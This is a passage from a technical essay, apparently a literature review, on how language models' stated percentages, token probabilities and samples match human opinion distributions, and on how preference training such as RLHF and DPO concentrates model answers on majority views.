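| Stated percentages | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0 | 0.635 | 1 |

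The conflict between the match rate and log loss disappears if they are computed from different outputs. A model that always answers "agree" but states the shares correctly gets the best possible score on both, and a developer who reads only the stated percentages will find nothing to fix. Training a model to state better percentages might also change its answers, because the same parameters produce both, but a score based on the percentages doesn't reward or penalize that change.

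### What temperature zero does to a matching model

At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At temperature 1 this changes nothing. At 0.5, the matching model's (0.45, 0.20, 0.35) becomes about (0.55, 0.11, 0.34), and as the temperature falls towards zero it approaches (1, 0, 0). At temperature zero, the matching model always gives the same answer, just like the one-answer model, and its total variation distance from the population rises from 0 to 0.55. The near-miss model always answers "disagree" at temperature zero, and its distance rises from 0.07 to 0.65.

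When a model always gives the same answer, neither a strictly proper rule nor a distance between distributions can reward spread, because the output has none. Among such models, the one that answers "agree" does best on the Brier score and total variation, the one that answers "neutral" does best on the ranked probability score and the Wasserstein distance, and log loss is infinite for all of them.

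Stated percentages can still describe a divided distribution at temperature zero, because temperature only affects which digits the model writes. If "45%, 20%, 35%" is the most probable text, the model writes it every time.

### Letters, sentences and small samples

If the model's whole answer is a single letter, next-token probabilities should match the frequencies of samples at temperature 1. Chatbots often write a sentence instead, or reason before they answer, and the probability of a letter at the start of the reply may then predict the answer poorly.

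*My Answer is C* (2024), which used questions from OpinionQA, found that first-token probabilities do not match the text answers of models tuned to follow instructions. *Look at the Text* (2024) compared the two methods on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Gemma-7b-Inst got 30.2% of the questions right by its first-token probabilities and 50.8% by its written answers. For Mistral-7b-Inst-0.2, the figures were 53.2% and 53.6%. Both models are small and old, but the comparison is easy to repeat on a new one.

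Repeated samples avoid this problem, but a few samples are as noisy as a small panel of respondents. With five samples, the matching model's average distance from the population would be 0.244, worse than the uniform model's 0.133. Stated percentages don't have this noise, so comparing them with a handful of samples favours the percentages.

### The earlier finding

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared the outputs on two sets of survey questions and a new dataset in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read some of 235 books. The researchers asked five models to represent groups such as Democrats or the people of a particular country, and measured the total variation distance between the models' answers and each group's real answers.

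Stated percentages gave distances between 0.226 and 0.291. Next-token probabilities gave distances between 0.455 and 0.550 for the three models with results, all worse than the uniform distribution's 0.363. GPT-4's distance was 0.229 with stated percentages, one of the best, and 0.550 with token probabilities, the worst of all.

Much of GPT-4's error came from probabilities that were too sharp. When Meister and colleagues applied temperature scaling, GPT-4's distance fell to 0.273. The same scaling barely helped Llama 3 70B, whose distance fell from 0.495 to 0.469.

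They also asked each model to write a sequence of 30 answers in one reply, as if 30 people had responded. The distances were between 0.278 and 0.328, which is 9% to 44% worse than for stated percentages. They call this difference the "knowledge-to-simulation gap". But 30 draws from the true human distribution would be 0.115 away from it on average, so sampling noise probably explains part of the gap, though it can't explain the poor results for token probabilities.

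*BehaviorBench* (2026) found that most general-purpose models came closer to human distributions when they stated a distribution directly than when the researchers sampled their answers. Models trained on records of human behaviour tended to do better when sampled. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second on sampled answers and last on stated distributions.

### Asking for a 70/30 split

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, first tested target distributions that require no knowledge of public opinion. They told GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, then asked it for one answer in each of 200 calls at temperature 1. It answered A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B every time, so the instruction affected its answer but didn't produce a split. Asked to choose 1 or 5 with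 equal probability, it always chose 1.

Raising the temperature would not have fixed this. The log probabilities of A and B differed by 14.75, and temperature T divides that difference by T. A 70/30 split needs a difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, which means a temperature of about 17. The highest setting was 2, and there B would come up about once in 1,600 calls. The instruction to split its answers made the model more certain, since the difference was only 6.50 without it.

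Rewording the request didn't help much either. On five targets, Jang and colleagues tried plain sampling and seven other prompts, including one that told the model about its bias and one that walked it through an algorithm for drawing at random. The average total variation distance was at least 0.43 with each of these prompts, compared with 0.03 when they asked for percentages or a list of 20 answers.

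That contrast is not very impressive, because the prompt had already given the model the target distribution to repeat. The model also put its 20 answers in nearly the same order every time, so the lists weren't random draws. When the researchers asked for a list of one, its answers collapsed again.

### The same test on public opinion

The survey experiment is more informative because the prompt did not contain the answer. Jang and colleagues took 100 OpinionQA questions with five ordered options and wrote 100 personas from the race, sex, age, education, income and party of people in a Pew survey. GPT-4o answered each question once as each persona, and the researchers pooled the 100 answers. They also asked GPT-4o for the population's distribution in a separate call with no persona.

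The pooled answers were 0.46 away from Pew's results on average, and the stated distribution was 0.22 away. With 100 draws and five options, a perfect sampler's error would average at most about 0.08, which is too small to explain the gap. Poorly chosen personas don't explain it either, since the distance was 0.48 when the researchers drew personas from the people who had answered each question.

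In a test of how much each persona's answers varied, GPT-4o answered 20 of the questions as each of 5 personas, 50 times per combination. In 57 of the 100 combinations it gave the same answer every time, and in 80 it gave one answer in more than 90% of calls.

A real person asked the same question 50 times would mostly repeat themselves, so a persona that always gives the same answer isn't necessarily wrong. But each persona represents many people who share the same six characteristics, and they don't all agree. If each persona gives only the most common answer among those people, the pooled sample loses all the disagreement within each group. The differences between personas did not make up for this loss.

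Stated percentages could have an advantage that would not carry over to a new survey, because Pew publishes its results and a model may have read some of them in training. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can check a stated distribution's accuracy in advance for a population without survey data. But they found that stating beat sampling even on the 25 questions where the stated percentages were worst, by 0.34 to 0.49.

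For uses that need an answer from each persona, they propose shuffling the options and rewording the question between calls. This cut the distance from 0.46 to 0.36. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' results suggest that shuffling can also flatten answers without making them more accurate. In two open models, though, the shuffled answers were closer to the distribution the model had stated than to the uniform one.

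The main limit is the choice of models. The survey results come from GPT-4o and three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all of which did better with stated percentages. Five other models were tested only with made-up targets, and their results varied. When asked for a 70/30 split, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer every time, while GPT-5.4 gave its more common answer 77% of the time. In another run, GPT-5.4 was 13 points off. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so we can't tell from these figures how often current models collapse. Jang and colleagues also link the collapse to training that teaches models to follow instructions.

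### Similar top answers, different shapes

In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) compared next-token probabilities with stated percentages, using World Values Survey answers from 66 countries and regions. They asked three open models to answer as people from each place and evaluated both outputs with OpinionQA's alignment score, which is based on the Wasserstein distance.

They also scored each output's top answer by how close it was on the scale to the most common human answer, with 1 for an exact match.

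| | Llama-3.1-70B | OLMo-3.1-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment, token probabilities | 0.804 | 0.779 | 0.765 |
| Alignment, stated percentages | 0.865 | 0.843 | 0.875 |
| Top answer, token probabilities | 0.813 | 0.748 | 0.799 |
| Top answer, stated percentages | 0.791 | 0.765 | 0.809 |

Stated percentages had clearly better alignment for every model, but the scores for top answers barely differed. A score based on the mode doesn't reflect differences in spread. In the worked question, (0.97, 0.01, 0.02) and (0.45, 0.20, 0.35) both give "agree" the highest probability, so both score 1 for the top answer, but their alignment scores are 0.575 and 1.

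Stated percentages therefore did better mostly because their spread was closer to that of people's answers. Liu and colleagues measured spread with a form of entropy that runs from 0 for a single answer to 1 for a uniform distribution. People's answers averaged 0.77. Without a country in the prompt, the models' token probabilities were much too concentrated, averaging between 0.17 and 0.51, while their stated percentages were a little too flat, averaging between 0.83 and 0.87.

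Despite similar top-answer scores, the two outputs from the same model had different top answers on about 37% of questions when the models answered for a particular country. The outputs were about equally close to people overall because they made their mistakes on different questions, so reporting only the average for each output would hide the disagreement.

### Why Mongolia came second

Flat stated percentages can produce odd rankings. When Liu and colleagues asked OLMo-3.1-32B for percentages without naming a country, its answers were closest to those of the United States, followed by Mongolia. They found Mongolia's rank hard to explain because the model had seen almost no Mongolian text.

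Mongolians' answers are spread quite evenly over the options. The uniform distribution scored 0.863 against Mongolia and 0.800 against the United States, while OLMo scored 0.888 and 0.892. OLMo's error was therefore 18% lower than the uniform distribution's for Mongolia and 46% lower for the United States. Its high score for Mongolia came mostly from the even spread of Mongolians' answers, as in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' analysis of other surveys.

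### Is a mixture of the two outputs a fair remedy?

Liu and colleagues propose mixing the two outputs, with weight w on the token probabilities and 1 − w on the stated percentages. They choose w to keep the mixture close to the stated percentages, with a penalty whenever the mixture's top answer differs from that of the token probabilities. They fit one weight for each model and dataset on some questions and test it on others.

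Across six models and three datasets, the mixture's top answer matched that of the token probabilities on 95.6% of questions, compared with 71.6% for the stated percentages alone. The total variation distance from people's answers rose from 0.288 to 0.338. Mongolia fell from second to tenth in OLMo's ranking.

The model does not give answers in the proportions of the mixture. Suppose its token probabilities are (0.02, 0.01, 0.97) and its stated percentages are exactly right, at (0.45, 0.20, 0.35). Giving the token probabilities a weight of 0.1 produces a mixture of (0.407, 0.181, 0.412). The mixture now has the same top answer as the token probabilities, so it counts as fully consistent with the model's behaviour. But the model would answer "disagree" 97% of the time, not 41%. The mixture is also a worse estimate of the population than the stated percentages.

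The paper scores the mixture by taking its rate of agreement with the model's top answers and subtracting its distance from people's answers. This weights the two equally, which few users would want. The mixture's average entropy on these datasets, 0.73, is very close to the human figure of 0.75, but averaging a distribution that is too sharp with one that is too flat tends to produce an entropy in between, and the distance from people's answers still increased.

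Liu and colleagues also compared the alignment scores with an outside test of everyday cultural knowledge, which covers 11 of the countries. They checked whether models had higher alignment scores for the countries they knew more about. This relationship was stronger for the mixture than for stated percentages in 10 of 12 comparisons. That is suggestive, though all 12 comparisons share the same 11 countries.

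The mixture seems useful for spotting rankings that depend on flat percentages, but comparing each score with the uniform distribution's score does that more directly. The paper's other recommendation is better because it has researchers report both the alignment score and how often the two outputs have the same top answer.

### Correcting the output afterwards

A researcher with some survey data can instead learn a correction to the model's probabilities. Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, fitted a regression that used the probability a model gave to an answer to estimate the share of people who chose it. They trained the regression on some questions from a survey and tested it on others.

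With prompts that did not describe any group, stated percentages had an average alignment score of 80.1 out of 100 before the correction, and repeated samples had 64.0. After the correction, the scores were nearly equal, at 85.1 and 84.6.

A correction can do well by learning how divided people usually are, even if the samples, only five per distribution, don't contain the missing information. Suppose that on the training questions people chose the model's answer half the time and each of the other two options a quarter of the time. The correction would turn the one-answer model's (1, 0, 0) into (0.50, 0.25, 0.25), cutting its total variation distance from 0.55 to 0.10. The corrected distribution still wouldn't reflect that "disagree" is more common than "neutral", and the model would still always answer "agree".

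Kambhatla and colleagues found that, for OLMo-2-7B, samples initially scored better than stated percentages on two of the three surveys.

### Predicting an answer or estimating a distribution

Wagner and Abend argue in *Express Your Doubts* that whether collapse is a fault depends on what the model was asked to do. They distinguish *response prediction*, where a model gives one answer and should be right as often as possible, from *distribution estimation*, where its probabilities should match how often each outcome occurs.

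*Express Your Doubts* gives the example of a coin that favours heads. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time. As in the probability-matching experiments, someone guessing an unseen toss should always say "heads", the likelier outcome. A model that makes this guess well will give "heads" a probability of 1, so it is a mistake to read that probability as the coin's chance of landing heads. The paper describes many findings of overconfidence in token probabilities as a "category error" of this kind.

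If a user asks for the chance of heads instead, the accurate reply is "60%". Wagner and Abend call this *second-order prediction*, because the model predicts a distribution instead of an outcome. Putting all the probability on one reply is now harmless, since that reply contains the whole distribution. They don't claim that current models do this well, and note that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, though better than token probabilities. (They also question whether a model should copy a population that is mistaken.)

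This argument explains some of the collapse in the survey experiments. To get token probabilities, Liu and colleagues asked for an answer from "a typical respondent" of a country, which invites the most common answer. To get stated percentages, they asked how the answers were distributed, so they were partly asking different questions.

The same is true of *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025), which compared stated percentages with samples in 120 settings, covering hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot replies. Stated percentages were closer to the annotators' split in 92.5% of settings on randomly chosen items and 98.3% on the most divisive ones. But they did better in only 28.3% of settings when the majority label was scored. The samples came from asking the model ten times for the most likely human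 label, so a model that gave the same label every time was following the instruction, which the majority score rewarded.

The argument doesn't apply to the results with coins and 70/30 targets, where the prompt explicitly asked for draws from a distribution. Some failures are wrong both as sampling and as guessing. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), who train models to close this gap, told a small model that a coin had a 0.5% chance of heads, and it gave "heads" a probability of 0.678. The correct probability would be 0.005 for sampling the coin and 0 for guessing the more likely side.

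### From stated percentages to users' answers

A model that scores well on stated percentages is good at estimating how other people answer. Meister and colleagues asked crowd workers to guess how groups had answered, and the workers' estimates were 0.250 away from the real distributions, compared with 0.204 for GPT-4. The researchers find such estimates unpromising for simulated surveys, because nobody would base a social science survey on participants' guesses about other people.

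When a user asks how Americans divide on abortion, the stated percentages are the answer, so the score applies directly. It also applies if a researcher uses a random number generator to draw simulated respondents from those percentages, as Meister and colleagues suggest. However, drawing the answers to each question separately loses the connections between one person's answers, so the simulated public could match Pew on abortion and on party support while showing no link between the two.

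The score for stated percentages is very weak evidence of how the model will respond when users ask for its own answer or use it to label comments. If a million people asked the model the worked question in the first table at temperature 1, about 970,000 would get the answer "agree", even though the model's stated percentages are perfect. A developer who cares about those answers has to score them, using the prompt and temperature that users get.

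One call per question can't distinguish the one-answer model from the matching model, because both commonly answer "agree". A few calls can detect complete collapse, because the matching model would give the same answer ten times in a row only about once in 2,700 attempts. Measuring the spread accurately takes far more answers, as it does with human respondents.

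## Training on single-answer rewards: how a majority becomes near-certainty

Scoring a finished model doesn't change it, but developers also use scores as *rewards* during training, which makes highly rewarded answers more likely. If the reward depends on one answer at a time, training moves the model toward always giving the answer that earns the highest reward on average.

### Why training ends on the best-rewarded answer

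Suppose answer i earns an average reward of rᵢ. A model that gives each answer with probability qᵢ then has an expected reward of

q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + q₃r₃.

The expected reward, like the match rate, is linear in the model's probabilities. Unless something else restrains the training, the model therefore ends up putting all its probability on the answer with the highest reward, however small that answer's lead. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question on which 51% of people prefer one reply and 49% the other. A reward that reflects this split is only slightly higher for the first reply, but a model that maximizes it never gives the second.

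The model approaches near-certainty gradually. In the simplest version of this training, an answer's probability grows when its expected reward is above the model's current average and shrinks when it is below. Suppose the uniform model starts training on the worked question with a reward of 1 for matching a randomly chosen respondent. Its average reward is 0.333, so "agree" and "disagree", with expected rewards of 0.45 and 0.35, both become more common at first. Once training raises the average above 0.35, "disagree" loses probability too.

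### A penalty for leaving the starting model

Developers usually restrain this process by subtracting a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its starting distribution, s. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, multiplied by a weight β, so training maximizes

Σ qᵢrᵢ − β Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/sᵢ).

We can find the best response as we did for log loss. Moving a small amount of probability, ε, from answer 2 to answer 1 changes the reward by ε(r₁ − r₂) and the penalty by εβ[ln(q₁/s₁) − ln(q₂/s₂)]. At the optimum these must be equal, which gives

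q₁/q₂ = (s₁/s₂) × e^((r₁ − r₂)/β).

The penalty is convex, so this is the only maximum. Training multiplies the model's old odds of a better-rewarded answer over a worse one by a factor that depends on the difference in reward. A large β keeps the factor close to 1. As β shrinks towards zero, the factor grows without limit and the model's probability concentrates on the best-rewarded answer.

Stopping training early has a similar effect. Under the simple training rule above, stopping after time t gives exactly the same model as training to the end with a penalty weight of 1/t. Xiao and colleagues note that OpenAI appears to have used early stopping, and argue that it can't remove the bias entirely because training still moves the model toward the wrong target.

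### From preferences to a power law

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the reward comes from people's choices. Raters compare two replies and pick the better one. Developers train a *reward model* to predict these choices, then train the language model to earn high rewards from it. The reward model usually assumes that the share of raters who prefer reply 1 to reply 2 is

e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)),

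which is the *Bradley–Terry model*. Developers fit it with log loss. Because log loss is strictly proper, a perfectly trained reward model recovers the raters' true split, and e^(r₁ − r₂) equals their odds, p₁/p₂. At this stage the system still has accurate information about the disagreement.

The second stage distorts it. Putting the raters' odds into the formula for the best response gives

q₁/q₂ = (s₁/s₂) × (p₁/p₂)^(1/β).

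*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) derives this result, which also applies to *direct preference optimization* (DPO). DPO trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model but has the same optimum. If the starting model gives two answers equal probability, the trained model's odds are the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β.

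Suppose raters split 60 to 40, so their odds are 1.5. With β = 1, the model also answers 60 to 40. With β = 0.1, its odds are 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, so it gives the more popular answer 98.3% of the time. Slocum and colleagues say that developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1.

| Raters' split | Majority answer, β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51/49 | 51% | 59.9% | 98.2% |
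| 60/40 | 60% | 98.3% | over 99.99% |
| 80/20 | 80% | 99.9999% | over 99.99% |

Training therefore does not always turn a narrow majority into a near-certainty. Slocum and colleagues argue that RLHF would make a model choose one of two synonyms nearly all the time even if people had no strong preference between them. For a 52 to 48 preference, this is true when β is 0.01, but when β is 0.1 the split becomes only about 69 to 31. If people are exactly indifferent, training doesn't change the starting odds.

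With three answers, each probability is proportional to the answer's share raised to the power 1/β. If raters' first choices on the worked question match the population shares and β is 0.1, the uniform model becomes (0.925, 0.0003, 0.075). "Neutral" gets almost no probability, though a fifth of people chose it. The total variation distance from the population rises from 0.133 to 0.475.

Take a 60 to 40 question, a model that starts at 50% for each answer, and the same penalty with β = 0.1. A reward of 1 for matching a random respondent leads the model to give the majority answer 88% of the time. A reward of 1 for matching the majority label raises this to 99.995%, and the result would be the same on a 51 to 49 question, because the label does not include the size of the majority.

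### When the starting model is the problem

With β = 1 the power equals 1 and has no effect, but the starting model still affects the result. Suppose it gives the less popular answer 90% of the time, while raters prefer the other answer 60 to 40. After training with β = 1, the model gives the more popular answer only 14% of the time, because the strong penalty preserves its starting bias. With β = 0.1 the penalty is weaker, and the model gives that answer 86.5% of the time, which exaggerates the raters' 60% majority.

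Training also moves a model away from the population's distribution when the model starts with the right one. If it already answers 60 to 40, as the raters do, training with β = 1 multiplies its odds by the raters' odds, giving 69 to 31.

Xiao and colleagues study this half of the formula. They show that the starting model can pass on its bias even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly. In extreme cases the minority's share approaches zero, which they call *preference collapse*. Replacing the Kullback–Leibler divergence with other measures from the same broad family doesn't remove the bias, they show.

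The penalty is the only part of the objective that resists collapse, and removing it would make the collapse worse, so it is a little misleading that both papers blame it. Slocum and colleagues explain the problem more precisely. They point out that β controls both how closely the model stays to its starting point and how spread out its answers are. Developers choose a small β so that the model can learn, and lose the spread as a side effect.

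Slocum and colleagues therefore give each job its own weight, α for spread and β for closeness. The trained model's odds become

(s₁/s₂)^(β/α) × (p₁/p₂)^(1/α).

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, a model that starts at 90 to 10 in favour of the majority answer ends at 65 to 35 when raters split 60 to 40. In their experiments, though, models did best with α between β and 1, because reply quality fell as α rose. They suggest that some of the disagreement in preference data is random error, in which case exaggerating the majority can be useful.

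### What the derivation assumes

The formula describes the end point of ideal training, in which the model can represent any distribution, training reaches the optimum and the reward model is accurate. With three or more answers, people's preferences may not fit the Bradley–Terry model. For example, a majority might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

The effect of β also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten is equivalent to dividing β by ten, so a developer who rescales the rewards changes how sharp the final model is.

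Here, p is the raters' split over which reply is better, and this may differ from the public's split over the question. Someone who disagrees with a statement may still prefer a reply that sets out both sides. The formula explains how training could turn a majority into near-certainty, but we need evidence from real models to know whether it does.

### Consensus questions and divided questions

The broadest comparison is Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SIMBENCH*, who tested how well 45 models predicted people's answers in 20 datasets, including surveys, moral dilemmas, economic choices and personality tests. Their score is

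S = 100 × (1 − TV(p, q)/TV(p, u)),

where u is the uniform distribution. A perfect prediction scores 100 and a uniform one scores 0. On the worked question this would give the near-miss model 47.5 and the one-answer model −312.5. The ratio becomes unstable when people are almost evenly divided, so Hu and colleagues divide by the average TV(p, u) for the whole dataset instead.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest score, 40.8. Most models scored below 20, and ten scored below zero.

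Hu and colleagues compared 13 *base models*, which have only learned to predict text, with versions tuned to follow instructions. They grouped the questions by the entropy of people's answers, from 0 (full agreement) to 1 (an even split). On the questions with the most agreement, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew, with a correlation of −0.942 across the groups. Above an entropy of about 0.8, which is a split of about 76 to 24 on a two-way question, tuning lowered the score. On Pew's figures, views on extramarital affairs fall below this level, with an entropy of 0.32, and views on pornography fall above it, at 0.90.

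The correlation is so strong partly because it uses group averages. Individual questions are much less predictable. A regression that included the dataset, the model and the entropy explained only 17% of the variation in the models' distances from people's answers.

The best base model scored 15.9, and several were barely better than uniform, so these results don't establish that base models can predict how a public divides. Their advantage on divisive questions may come mostly from flat predictions, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argued about other surveys.

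Hu and colleagues also used different outputs for the two kinds of model, taking next-token probabilities from the base models and stated percentages from the tuned ones. When they tried token probabilities on several tuned models, the scores were much lower, often far below zero. The tuned models' losses on divided questions therefore appear even with the output that gives them higher scores, and their actual answers are probably more concentrated than the main results suggest.

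### Two opposing effects

Tuning raised the score by 4.72 points on average in a regression that controlled for the dataset, the model family and how divided people were. Hu and colleagues split this into two effects. Tuning lowered the entropy of the models' predictions by about 0.11, and each unit of entropy added 15.6 points, so the drop in entropy lowered the score by 1.74 points. The other effect raised the score by 6.46 points, a gain they attribute to better understanding of instructions and of the group in the prompt.

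The direction of the effect is plausible, but the numbers depend on strong assumptions. Nobody varied the models' entropy experimentally, so other differences between flat and sharp predictions could explain part of the 15.6 points. The 6.46 points are the remainder that entropy doesn't explain, including the effect of switching from token probabilities to stated percentages.

Hu and colleagues attribute the trade-off to the direction of the divergence. Base models minimize KL(p, q), which penalizes them for missing anything people say. Training with rewards and a penalty minimizes the divergence in the other direction, which lets a model ignore some of the target's peaks. I doubt that this matters much for a multiple-choice question, because a model that can give any probabilities to three options can match its target exactly, and both directions then have the same minimum. The derivation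 above suggests that the cause is the target itself, which is much sharper than people's preferences when β is small.

### Stage by stage

Tuning usually has several stages. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate example replies. Developers may then use DPO or RLHF, followed by reinforcement learning with *verifiable rewards*, where a program checks whether the model's answer is correct, for instance on a maths problem.

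Jang and colleagues tested OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model, after each training stage. They asked it to draw 200 answers from each of five made-up distributions, such as a fair coin or a 70/30 split.

| Stage | Average total variation distance from the target |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 |
| After DPO | 0.411 |
| After verifiable rewards | 0.442 |

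About 41% of the increase came during supervised fine-tuning, 44% during DPO and 15% during training with verifiable rewards. These figures don't isolate the effect of each method, because each stage builds on the previous one. DPO might have caused a larger or smaller increase in a model that hadn't had supervised fine-tuning first.

Jang and colleagues also compared base and tuned versions of three other models. The average distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. There were exceptions. For example, the tuned Llama model came closer to the 70/30 target than the base model did.

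The base models had three worked examples in their prompts and the tuned models had none, which could explain some of the gap. To remove this difference, the researchers kept the prompt the same and added different amounts of the parameter change from tuning to the base model. For Qwen2.5-7B, the distance rose steadily from 0.198 with none of the change to 0.459 with all of it, and to 0.519 with 125% of it. Extra training on code, without instructions, didn't have this effect. The code version of Qwen2.5-7B had a distance of 0.168, slightly lower than the base model's 0.203.

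This is good evidence that instruction tuning changes how these small models sample. It is weaker evidence about public opinion, because the targets were in the prompt. On SimBench, which uses real human answers but scores stated percentages, the stages of OLMo-2 have a less regular pattern:

| OLMo-2 size | Base | Supervised | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 | −21.4 |
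| 13 billion | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 | 9.6 |
| 32 billion | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 | 18.3 |

Every training stage made the smallest model worse. In the two larger models, supervised fine-tuning lowered the score, and DPO then recovered most of the loss or raised the score above where it started. Optimizing for preferences doesn't always make a model worse at estimating how people answer, even if it makes the model's own answers more concentrated.

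### Newer models

Jang and colleagues tested larger and more recent models on the same five targets. The average distance was 0.29 for GPT-5.4, 0.35 for Gemini 3 Flash, 0.39 for DeepSeek V3.2, and 0.47 for both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B. The distance was above 0.20 in 21 of the 25 tests. So larger models have the problem too, though its size varies a lot.

These tests had no matching base models, so they can't show how much of the error came from tuning. SimBench tested no models newer than the generation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1.

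### Verifiable rewards and disagreement between annotators

Verifiable rewards suit problems with one right answer. Ni and colleagues asked whether models trained on them are worse at predicting how human annotators disagree. They compared the DeepSeek-R1 series with RLHF models built on the same base, at five sizes from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. The models stated what percentage of annotators would choose a label in each of five datasets.

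On items where the minority made up between a third and a half of the annotators, the R1 models were closer to the real split in only 18% of 50 comparisons. On randomly chosen items they were closer in 62%.

The averages for the divided items show a smaller difference than the 18% might suggest. These figures average the reported distances over the five datasets:

| | No examples in the prompt | Five examples |
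|---|---|---|
| RLHF models, answering directly | 0.260 | 0.243 |
| RLHF models, reasoning first | 0.211 | 0.238 |
| R1 models | 0.246 | 0.264 |

Without examples, the R1 models did worse than RLHF models that reasoned first but slightly better than RLHF models that answered directly. Reasoning itself doesn't seem to explain why the R1 models did worse, since it helped the RLHF models, and making the R1 models reason for longer rarely made a significant difference.

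Always predicting 50% would have beaten all of these averages, because on items with a minority of at least a third it is never wrong by more than 0.167. The models' errors were larger because they often predicted lopsided splits or put the majority on the wrong side. If the R1 models' predictions were more extreme, that could explain why they did poorly on divided items and better on random ones, since annotators agree on most random items. SimBench's tuned models showed the same pattern.

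The difference is also hard to attribute to verifiable rewards, because only the 671-billion-parameter R1 model was itself trained by reinforcement learning on such rewards. DeepSeek made the four smaller R1 models by supervised training on text that the largest one had generated, so they learned from rewards only indirectly.

An earlier version of the study, *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreements?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025), left the causes to future work. The published version adds a close reading of 40 items on which DeepSeek-R1 and its RLHF counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, disagreed. In 85% of them, R1's output focused on the annotation guidelines and treated people as applying them in the same way, while V3's output took people's different backgrounds into account. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on maths and code encourages R1's approach, a reasonable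 but untested explanation.

### Is the reward really to blame?

Supervised fine-tuning is the most serious rival explanation, because it can concentrate answers without any reward. According to Jang and colleagues, Mistral's makers describe its tuning as supervised only, yet the model's distance from the targets more than doubled. Supervised training minimizes log loss, so it should reproduce the spread of its examples, but that spread has little to do with how the public would answer. The examples are usually polished replies in a consistent style, often with only one for each prompt.

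The content of the training examples seems to matter. SimBench includes results for Centaur, a version of Llama-3.1-70B that researchers trained on people's choices in psychology experiments. It scored 8.5, compared with 1.2 for the base model and 16.6 for the ordinary tuned version. Unlike the ordinary version, it did better as people became more divided, so further training doesn't have to favour questions on which people agree.

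The choice of raters could also matter, and may have caused the shift in opinions that Santurkar and colleagues found in OpenAI's tuned models. If the public splits 60 to 40 but the raters split 40 to 60, a model that follows the power law with β = 0.1 gives the public's preferred answer only 1.7% of the time. The raters' majority answer wins, by a margin that depends on β. Raters who nearly all agree could produce a model with concentrated answers even with β = 1. Comparing a trained model's answers with those of its own raters would help separate these causes, but none of these studies did so.

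Raters may also prefer answers that sound typical. Suppose they have no preference about content, but when one answer is twice as likely as another under the starting model, they choose the likelier one 59% of the time. This adds about half the logarithm of the starting model's probability to the reward. With β = 0.1, that preference alone would move a model from a 60–40 split between two answers to about 92–8. Testing this would require comparisons between answers that differ in familiarity but not in content.

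These studies are consistent with the claim that common tuning methods concentrate a model's answers and that rewards for single answers don't penalize this concentration. They don't show that pursuing benchmark accuracy caused the collapse, because none of them trained a model to match majority answers on surveys.

Losing some of this variety may be an improvement. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions, with five replies to each. The base model usually argued for one side, and its replies often differed. The chat model's replies were more alike, but many more of them presented both sides. On a second set of open-ended questions, most of what the chat model left out was unhelpful.

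By this paper's standard, a user who reads one reply may see more of the disagreement after tuning. That is a good defence of a chatbot that can write several paragraphs, but it doesn't explain the survey results, where the model has to choose one option and can't describe the others.

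## Training towards the population's shares

Language models first learn to predict text by minimizing log loss (often called *cross-entropy*, especially when the target is a whole distribution). This loss is lowest on average when the model's probabilities match the true shares, so the simplest way to train a model towards a divided population is to keep the loss and use people's answers as the labels. Reinforcement learning is harder to adapt because it rewards answers one at a time, and a single answer doesn't show how the model's answers are distributed.

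### One vote at a time

Log loss averaged over individual respondents' answers equals log loss against the shares, −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ. Training on one randomly chosen answer at a time therefore has the same expected loss as training on the shares, and the same model probabilities minimize it.

*Same Target, Different Basins* (Gheibi and Ghazizadeh, 2026) shows that the individual training steps from single votes also match those from the full shares on average. A model gives each answer a raw score and converts the scores into probabilities. Under log loss, each step pushes an answer's score up or down by the gap between the target and the model's probability. For the uniform model on the worked question, the full shares push the three scores by (0.117, −0.133, 0.017). A single "agree" vote gives much larger pushes, (0.667, −0.333, −0.333), and raises only "agree". Averaging the pushes from all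 three kinds of vote, weighted by how many people cast each, gives (0.117, −0.133, 0.017) again.

Training on single votes is noisier. The extra variance is 1 − Σ pᵢ², which equals the Brier floor (0.635 here) and is zero on questions where everyone agrees.

Gheibi and Ghazizadeh compared the methods on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with about 50 human labels each. They trained the same image classifier on different targets and measured its log loss against the human shares:

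| Training target | Log loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full shares | 0.510 | 86.9% |
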